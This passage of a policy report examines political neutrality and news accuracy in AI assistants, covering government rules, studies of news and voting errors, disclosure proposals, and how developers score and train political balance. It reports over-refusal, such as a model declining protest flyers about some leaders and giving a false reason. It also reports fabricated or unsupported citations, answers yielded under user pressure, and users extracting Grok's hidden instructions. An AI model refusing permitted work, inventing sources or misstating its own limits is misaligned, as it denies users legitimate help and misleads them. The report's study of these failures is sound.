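Companies have so far written their own norms, but governments have also started to define neutral AI. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Most scientists and editors could accept the wording of the "truth-seeking" principle, which, according to GovExec (2025), requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

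The "ideological neutrality" principle is more contentious. It requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, described DEI as the order's main target. This definition of neutrality is not neutral, because it names one side's ideas as dogma and none of the other side's. A later president could keep the wording and replace DEI with nationalism or free-market economics.

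The order's best-known complaint could have been addressed without such a definition. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. Those pictures were historically inaccurate, so the truth-seeking principle would have covered them without any judgment about ideology.

The rules that carry out the order are milder than the order's title suggests. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued them in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which requires agencies to include terms on the two principles in new contracts for language models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the memo. Mondaq's *In Bid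 to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly calls for vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them. Axios thought the memo read more like the usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and found the word "woke" only where it cites the order's name.

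A government may reasonably specify what it buys, and asking for documentation is among the least intrusive ways to do so. But companies often sell agencies much the same model that everyone else uses, so a developer that wants federal contracts might change how its model discusses race or gender for all its users. Nobody outside the company would know whether officials had asked for the change or the company had guessed what they wanted. Chinese rules go much further. Since August 2023, they have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which makes agreement with the state's ideology an explicit condition of operating.

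Officials can also apply pressure without any definition. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after a test in which several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking depends mostly on values and on which events one counts, so a good assistant would have compared the presidents' records and let the user rank them. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had declined to rank them.

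## How faithfully do assistants report the news, and what should they disclose?

An assistant that chooses good sources and treats both sides of the tariff dispute fairly can still get the news wrong. It may attribute a figure to the statistics office that the office never published, or give last year's price rise as this year's. Journalists and researchers have found many such errors since early 2025, but the error rate varies widely with the product, the question and the date of the test.

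### The broadcasters' test of 2025

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest studies of how assistants answer news questions. The BBC led the research. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists judged about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions and exclude answers to extra local ones.

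The journalists found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, major inaccuracies 20% and missing context 14%.

Gemini considerably raised the overall and sourcing figures. It had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, 18% of answers would have had serious sourcing problems, and about 34% would have had a significant problem of any kind. The four assistants had similar rates of major inaccuracy, from 18% to 22%, so the combined rate of one in five answers is more representative of assistants in general than the other two figures.

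The test may have made Gemini's most common fault more frequent. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, a request few ordinary users make. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check, often by writing something like "according to CBC News" and then linking to another site or giving no link. The EBU thinks Gemini may have been responding to the request by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting.

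Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so even while giving the date of his death. Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Other problems involved sources. Perplexity found nothing from a Georgian broadcaster on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but claimed that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Finland's Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", links that make an answer look well researched but do not support it.

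Assistants did worst on complicated or fast-moving stories. Sourcing aside, 46% of answers about how Trump calculated the tariffs had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

These figures describe products that are long out of date, since ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. The judges also worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison fairer, but it could not stop a journalist from being too strict with all four. No one graded search results or news articles in the same way, so the study can't show whether people would have been better informed by getting their news another way. However, the study may have overstated how well the assistants normally perform, because broadcasters that usually block AI crawlers let them in for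 the test.

The BBC had run an earlier round, with answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of several assistants, which would tend to hide an improvement, and had more questions about developing stories, which would tend to exaggerate one.

No third round of the research has established how current assistants compare. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that the organizers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

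*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an older study published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested only attribution. Researchers at the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. ChatGPT Search, the only tool that answered every query, was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Paid tools gave confidently wrong answers more often than their free counterparts. Because the task has one correct answer, the results depend much less on judges' opinions than the EBU's do, though people rarely ask an assistant to identify an excerpt.

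### Better on propaganda, worse on deadlines

By mid-2026, AI assistants were better than search engines at recognizing foreign propaganda. For the test mentioned earlier, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while four search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

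The scoring was lenient on the search engines. A search engine passed if it returned a single relevant link that did not simply repeat the falsehood, even if a reader might never have opened it. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may account for many of the failures. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered.

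NPR asked its questions only in English. When it asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard asked about a similar petition in a separate test that included prompts in Mandarin, and Copilot repeated the false claim and cited a site from a network of fake news outlets.

Assistants also depend on other people's fact-checking. Abu-Fadel reports on research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, but 76% of those that none had covered. An assistant that drew readers away from fact-checkers could therefore become less accurate.

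Voting rules are a harder test in some ways, because they differ from state to state and few articles correct mistakes about them. Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that people type into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

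McQue (2026) brought the findings to a wider audience the day before the election in an NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic said the researchers had done some of their testing through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit responded that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said only that it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

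Anthropic's objection would be a good one if the website had given better answers than the developer interface, since most voters would use the website. The nonprofit's comparison weakens that objection, though the comparison was an internal check. Other companies also build products on the developer interface, so mistakes there can reach voters too.

A more encouraging study before the midterms, States United's *AI and Elections*, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had become more accurate on common voter questions, although their answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. In a statement about the study, States United criticized AI products for failing to direct voters to official sources. A link to the election office is more useful than a well-written paragraph when a voter asks about a registration deadline.

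### What an answer should tell its user

Most of these failures would be easier to spot if assistants disclosed a few facts about each claim. Readers could then catch some of the mistakes, and the disclosures take little space, as the tariff answer shows.

| Failure | Disclosure | Wording in an answer about tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| The link does not support the claim | A source beside each claim | "Food prices rose 3%, according to the statistics office", with a link to the table |
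| Old information looks current | The date of the fact and of the source | "in the year to October, in figures published last week" |
| A guess sounds certain | How strong the evidence is, and why | "probably between 10% and 30% of the rise, because economists disagree about how much shops pass on" |
| A campaign site looks like a newspaper | Who runs it, or that it does not say | "according to a website run by a group that campaigns against the tariffs" |
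| Memory looks like research | A notice that the assistant did not search | "I haven't searched for this, and my information may be a year old" |

Assistants need to put citations beside individual claims because a list at the end doesn't show which source supports which claim. For the EBU study, Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico with nine links. It used three of them, and another led to a 2012 article about mumps. About one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited pages, according to a paper from Washington University in St. Louis cited by NPR. If each claim carried that risk independently, $1-(8/9)^5$, or about 45%, of answers with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, which would make the share lower.

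Uncertainty is harder to disclose than a date, because the assistant has to recognize it first. The EBU found that assistants declined only 0.5% of questions, and a BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when the right answer was that nobody knew. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of responses repeating false claims rose from 18% to 35%. If all the other answers rejected the false claim, correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. But the answers became less reliable, because the error rate among questions the tools did answer rose from about 26% to 35%.

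A warning also has to come early enough for people to see it. In the propaganda test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and credited it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention that official confirmation was missing until the sixth paragraph. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and EBU published with their study, recommends that assistants convey the level of certainty a statement warrants. This suggests that they should express doubt in the same sentence as the claim.

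An assistant should mention who owns a source only when the owner, such as a party, a government or a campaign, has a stake in the subject. It doesn't need to list Reuters' shareholders each time it cites Reuters. It should also say when a site hides who runs it. In NewsGuard's test before the midterms, chatbots almost never identified partisan sites as partisan.

Assistants don't need to search for everything. When a Dutch broadcaster asked Gemini whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini wrote that the answer was too widely known to need a link. That was reasonable, but Gemini also gave no link when it named Francis as pope, and a reader could not tell which answer was out of date. Assistants should therefore show the notice whenever a fact could have changed since the model was trained.

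An assistant should put disclosures that change what a claim means, such as the claim's date or a partisan source, in the text of its answer. The rest can be one tap away, because five disclosures in every sentence would make the answer unreadable.

### What a company should tell the public

Readers can't tell from a single answer that an assistant has begun to avoid certain sources. Whether it avoids them depends partly on its system instructions, the text that a company places before each conversation and that users normally don't see. Three episodes at xAI in 2025 show how much a few lines of these instructions can change an assistant's answers.

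In February, users got Grok to reveal its instructions, which included a line to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. While the line was in force, Grok could have answered a question about misinformation with accurate, properly cited articles and not disclosed that it had ignored others.

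On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, bypassing its review process. It promised to publish the instructions and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. People noticed the change within hours because the claims appeared in unrelated answers. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

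Publishing the instructions did not prevent the third episode, in July, when Grok praised Hitler. xAI said afterwards that a software update had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. The published text evidently left out some of the instructions Grok was following. A company therefore has to publish the instructions that are actually running, including any that other software adds, and someone outside the company should be able to confirm that the published version is complete.

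A dated record of changes matters as much as the current text. Anthropic has published the main instructions for its Claude apps since August 2024. After the voting test, it told NPR that it had recently updated them to improve Claude's replies to people who ask for voting advice, and anyone can compare the versions to see what changed. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot, but its statement gave outsiders no versions to compare. After the propaganda test, the failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft stopped producing AI summaries. That may have been a sensible repair, but outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft fixed the general problem or only those queries.

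Besides the instructions, a company should publish a source policy that names its search providers and licensing partners, lists any outlets it blocks or favours, and explains how it makes these choices. British law will soon require something similar of Google's AI search features, but not of standalone assistants. The company should include changes to the policy in the same record, because a new search provider could alter the news people receive more than a new instruction would.

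Companies can fairly object that such details help spammers and propagandists. They could publish the criteria and the named outlets but withhold the technical signals that catch fake sites. A harder problem for disclosure is that much of a model's behaviour comes from training and appears in no written instruction. Even when there is a written rule, the model may not follow it. NPR asked five chatbots for voting recommendations for imaginary voters. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates for some of the voters after reporters pressed them, usually by saying the user was in a hurry.

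The New Republic reports that in 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which a company that steers its chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. An openly socialist or conservative assistant would presumably be allowed. The policy seems to cover secret steering like the February change to Grok, but officials would have to decide what counts as ideological, and the 2025 order against "woke AI" shows how one-sided that decision can be.

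### Nutrition labels for answers

Some researchers want to put the main disclosures in a standard label. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) recommends "nutrition labels" that show the public where AI news comes from and what has shaped it. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief on Britain and the EU, proposes that labels show which kinds of sources an answer draws on. As assistants become more personalized, the same labels could let users choose the kinds of sources they want.

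A label on the tariff answer might read: "Four sources: one official, two newspapers, one campaign group. Newest: last week. Searched the web: yes. Used your stored details: no." People could read this in a few seconds, and a standard format would let them compare assistants. Software should fill in the label from the record of what the assistant retrieved, because a model might also fabricate a description of its own sources.

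Such a label shows which sources an answer used, but an answer can cite excellent sources and still make claims that none of them supports. Interface argues that a label showing public service media guarantees trustworthy results, but the EBU study contradicts this. Copilot's out-of-date vaccine trial came from the BBC, and Gemini used a satirical segment from Radio France as serious evidence about Musk's salute, with an altered quotation. A useful label would therefore also report how often the assistant's citations support its claims, as measured by someone other than its developer.

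### Do people use what companies disclose?

Few people seem to notice labels or open the sources. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, across nine countries, an average of 24% of people said they had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week. The figure is low partly because little content is labelled, and it doesn't measure whether labels changed what people believed.

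Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links in its answers, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often do. The share may be higher because these people are keener readers. Browsing records show a lower rate still. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when an AI summary appeared in search results, they clicked on a link inside it in only 1% of visits. They also clicked on ordinary search links about half as often as they did without a summary.

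People may rely on a citation without opening it. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that links trust in AI answers to the news brands behind them. If a familiar name is enough to reassure readers, a citation that doesn't support its claim is worse than none, because readers may believe the mistake on the strength of the newspaper's reputation. The newspaper can lose trust too. In BBC research quoted by the EBU, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

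Disclosure can still work on people who notice it. In one of the experiments described earlier, a general warning before a conversation made AI persuasion less effective, but in another, many people overlooked advertising inside a chatbot's answers. A short, visible notice that an answer is based on old information or a campaign website is therefore more likely to work than a link to a policy page.

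Disclosure can also help people who never read it, by changing what companies do. For example, Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies of food labelling in 2019 and found that labels cut the calories people consumed by about 7%, while manufacturers reduced the trans fat in their products by about 64%. Health campaigns and legal limits on trans fat probably contributed to the second figure, but companies do seem to want to avoid publishing unfavourable numbers about their products.

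A main gateway would also have so many users that even a tiny minority of careful readers could catch errors. Suppose 2 million people receive the same wrong figure for food prices, 1% of them open the source, and one in 200 of those spots the mistake and reports it. The company would receive 100 reports, while a service with 2,000 users would probably receive none. It is therefore worth requiring a large assistant to cite a source for each claim, even if 99% of its users ignore the citations, as long as the company makes errors easy to report and reads the reports.

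The other 99% still need a correct answer the first time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better response when he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. An assistant that millions rely on for news should do this without being asked. Before it answers, it should reopen each page it is about to cite, check that the page supports the claim, and remove or qualify the claim if it doesn't.

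## How can a model be trained and tested for these norms?

Training a model to treat both sides of the tariff dispute fairly requires a way to score its fairness, and training changes the model in whatever way raises that score. The way a company measures political balance therefore affects how its next model behaves, as well as what the public learns about the current one.

### How OpenAI scores a single answer

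OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test based on the company's Model Spec. The test has five questions on each of 100 topics, taken from American party platforms and cultural disputes over issues such as parenting. The five questions range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral question about the border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version describes the country as being invaded.

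A model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria, then reads each answer. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking and told it to penalize five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- repeating and amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for only one
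- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at their worst. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Their most common faults were stating opinions as their own, covering only one side, and escalating the user's language.

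Many slightly flawed answers or a few very bad ones could produce an average score of 0.1, so that score doesn't mean that 10% of answers were biased. The rubric is also strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

### How Anthropic scores a pair of answers

Anthropic tests for political even-handedness by comparing a model's answers to paired prompts, which are requests that differ only in political side. The current set has 1,350 pairs, made from 150 American political topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, analysis and humour. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains the scoring.

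Suppose a model is given a pair of prompts, one for an essay arguing that the tariffs helped the country and one for an essay arguing that they harmed it. A grader compares the essays' evidence and persuasiveness, then assigns probabilities to A (the first is better), B (the second is better) and C (they are similarly helpful). The pair counts as even-handed if C is above 50%, so it would pass if the grader gave 9% to A, 29% to B and 62% to C. If the essay against the tariffs had much better statistics and C fell to 45%, the pair would fail.

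The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The comparison was not entirely equal, because only GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system instructions.

Scores have since risen. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Its latest figure, published in October 2026, is 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, found no stated number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result, according to its *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site ran its own 36 pairs on two of the models, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and between 34 and 36 passed.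 Even a perfect result on so few pairs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

The improvement in Mythos 5.1 came mainly from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user. People do use assistants for both, but neither has much to do with whether an assistant reports the tariffs fairly.

A model can also score highly while consistently favouring one side. At 98.3%, about 23 of the 1,350 pairs fail, and the score would be the same whether those failures all favoured the left, all favoured the right, or were split evenly. Anthropic could show which is the case by publishing how many failures favoured each side.

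The two tests have different strengths and share some gaps.

| What a model might do | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Add its own opinion to every answer | Penalizes it | May pass it, if both answers are equally helpful |
| Write a better essay for one side when users ask for each | Has few ways to notice | Fails the pair |
| Invent equally impressive statistics for both sides | May miss it | May pass it |
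| Draw most of its news from one side's newspapers | Leaves it out of scope | Does not measure it |

### Even-handed and wrong

The third row matters most for news. Anthropic's criteria for arguing a position cover evidence and persuasiveness, including "emotional resonance" and rhetorical devices. They include accuracy only for explanations, analysis and advice. A model could therefore do well even if it claimed in one essay that the tariffs had created 40,000 steel jobs and in the other that they had destroyed 40,000, when in the running example they created 4,000.

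A truthful model can also fail a test that compares its answers to opposing requests. If food prices rose, an honest assistant can offer much more to someone who asks for evidence that they rose than to someone who asks for evidence that they fell. The grader might mark the two answers as uneven, and training on that score would reward false balance. Developers can avoid this by using paired requests only for questions of value or disputed fact, and by testing settled facts separately against correct answers.

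The reward models that score answers during training can be politically biased. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The resulting models also tended to score left-leaning political statements higher, although they were not trained to do so. The cause is unclear.

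Different graders don't always agree about the same pair either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% Anthropic found among human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so graders will often agree by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55 for the two models, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

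The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, or in which one side got stronger evidence. Claude failed these pairs. Claude's grading is better for a news assistant, since a user learns nothing from being told that tariffs are complex.

### What Democrats and Republicans perceive

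Another approach is to ask the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans from both parties judge answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

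The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence than the Republicans'. People often see neutral coverage as hostile to their own side. In a 1985 experiment, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television news, and each group considered it biased against them. This tendency could explain why Republicans perceived a left-wing slant, but it would lead Democrats to perceive a right-wing one.

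Perceived slant is a flawed target because an accurate answer looks slanted to people who believe something false. If most supporters of the government think food prices fell, they may see the official 3% rise as opposition propaganda. Another problem is that people in experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered a chatbot unbiased when it agreed with them. Ratings from supporters of both parties are therefore most useful for wording and for questions of value. If Democrats and Republicans both think an answer describes the case for the tariffs unfairly, the developer should probably rewrite it.

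Westwood and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced, so their study is more useful as an example of how to test assistants than as evidence about today's assistants. Their method also measures how people who disagree with each other perceive an answer, which model graders can only estimate.

### What "less than 0.01%" can mean

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things like homework, recipes and code, where political bias rarely comes up. The overall rate therefore doesn't show how often answers to news questions are biased, which is what people who use it for news need to know.

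OpenAI hasn't published that figure, but a rough calculation can give an upper limit. It rests on three assumptions: the true rate is the full 0.01%, every biased response answered the kind of question in the table's row, and each question gets one response. The news shares are Minici and colleagues' estimates for AI assistants in general. The politics and elections shares are Anthropic's figures for American conversations with Claude in autumn 2026, so they may not match ChatGPT in 2025.

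| Responses counted | Share of all responses | Highest possible rate of bias |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Politics, policy and social issues | 5.75% | 0.17%, or 1 in 575 |
| News, higher estimate | 5% | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| News, lower estimate | 1.3% | 0.77%, or 1 in 130 |
| Elections and voting | 0.51% | 1.96%, or 1 in 51 |

All of these rates are low, and the true ones could be lower. But the same model's rate can be 200 times higher when it is calculated only on election questions. And at 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 250,000 biased responses.

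The overall rate of biased answers also depends on what people ask. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in its earlier sample. If ChatGPT's traffic changed in the same way and 2% of its election answers were biased, those answers alone would raise its overall rate from 0.01% to 0.1% for the day, with no change to the model. A company whose assistant is a main news gateway should therefore publish separate rates for news, politics and elections.

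Those rates should cover obscure contests as well as national controversies. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. OpenAI took many of its topics from the national parties' platforms, which are unlikely to mention local races such as those for county judge.

The test's largest omission for news is web search, which OpenAI excluded because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. ChatGPT might score well on tone for calmly summarizing the Kalamazoo Beacon's stories about one candidate, even though every source it used was campaign material.

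### Other languages

Both companies concentrated on American politics, and OpenAI did its detailed evaluation in English. OpenAI says early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are the same across regions. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) gives reason to doubt that an English test is enough. The study covers 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, with about 74,000 passages.

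For each combination, such as one model writing about immigration in Thai, the researchers collected ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. They trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, and used it to place the neutral ones on a scale between the two. If a model's neutral passages about immigration fall exactly halfway in English but closer to the favourable side in Thai, its neutral writing takes a different position in each language, even when measured against its own passages for and against.

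The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. No language's answers leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't correct the problem by shifting all Thai answers slightly to one side. The pattern was also similar across models, so a user who distrusted one assistant's answer in Thai would gain little by asking another.

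However, the systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the requests were worded differently. A test with one wording per topic is therefore an unreliable measure of how a model treats that topic. Translation may also account for some of the language effect, because the researchers used only one set of translated phrases. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16 units on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

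Amayuelas and colleagues also graded pairs of passages with a method like Anthropic's, and 14.5% were uneven. The worst topics for every model were gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs passed. In uneven pairs, the passage in favour was better 11.5 times as often as the passage against. The wording of the requests may have contributed to this, since those for the negative side included softer words such as "questioning", while those for the positive side included "promoting" and "defending".

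The choice of grader had a large effect here too. Three graders from different companies judged the same pairs, and the share they passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That gap is larger than the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, so a score of 98% means little unless the company also names the grader. The graders agreed on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured, so those findings are more dependable than any single percentage.

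### Criticism of political leaders

A test based on American disputes can also miss how a model treats other governments. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) found that models generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when asked in Mandarin. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found differences even in English.

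In March 2026, the Board's researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five, including the United States and Japan, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the first five places and 14% about the other five. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied.

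The average hides large differences between models. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about restrictive governments and none about permissive ones. The corresponding rates were 24% and 23% for GPT-5.2, and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about restrictive governments and 16% about permissive ones. It declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. One of its refusals included the false claim that it could not write such a flyer about Xi "or any other political leader".

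Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's own test of political balance, so someone who had seen only that result would not have expected the Board's 59%. The results are compatible because Anthropic asked mostly about American policy disputes and used its own system prompt, while the Board asked for protest material and used a generic one.

The Board did not test factual news questions, and a model that won't write a flyer may still report accurately on protests in Bangkok. But the results are a good reason for developers to test such questions. For example, developers could ask a model the same question about corruption in each of 50 governments and compare how directly it answers.

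### From a written norm to a trained habit

A developer might publish a norm, such as describing each side of a dispute in terms its own supporters would accept. To train a model to follow it, the developer still has to turn the norm into examples and scores, and each step can distort it.

A developer can train a new model on good answers to many questions, written by people or an existing model. Training adjusts the new model's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. This teaches tone and structure quickly, but the model also copies faults in the examples. If every example about immigration uses one party's vocabulary, the model will probably learn that vocabulary.

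**Reward.** The developer next has the model write several answers to the same question and scores them. Suppose one answer about the tariffs presents both arguments well and gets 0.9, while another gives the opposition a single sentence and gets 0.4. Over many rounds, reinforcement learning makes answers like the first more likely and those like the second less so. The scores can come from people, from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from a language model with a written rubric. OpenAI says it built its political bias test to train its models as well as test them.

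**Character training.** Anthropic also rewards Claude for matching a list of traits written in the first person, some in use since early 2024. One is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is that it should respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Anthropic explained in 2024 that Claude writes messages relevant to a trait, drafts several replies to each and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. The company then trains Claude on those rankings. This saves human labour, but any mistake in Claude's idea of fairness can carry over into the next version.

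The traits can also conflict with other norms. Under one trait, it is not Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. A user who thinks the tariffs doubled food prices needs to hear that prices rose 3%, but a model that took the trait too literally might not correct the mistake. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

**System instructions** are the last layer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that Claude's instructions repeat the norms of political balance it has already learned in training. A company can change these instructions within hours, and Anthropic says they can make a substantial difference. A single line can also make an assistant worse, as the February 2025 change to Grok showed.

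Anthropic's system prompt applies only in its own apps, so the score without a system prompt is the better guide for a news assistant that another company builds on Claude. For such an assistant, training is also a more dependable source of balance than instructions.

### Learning balance from slanted examples

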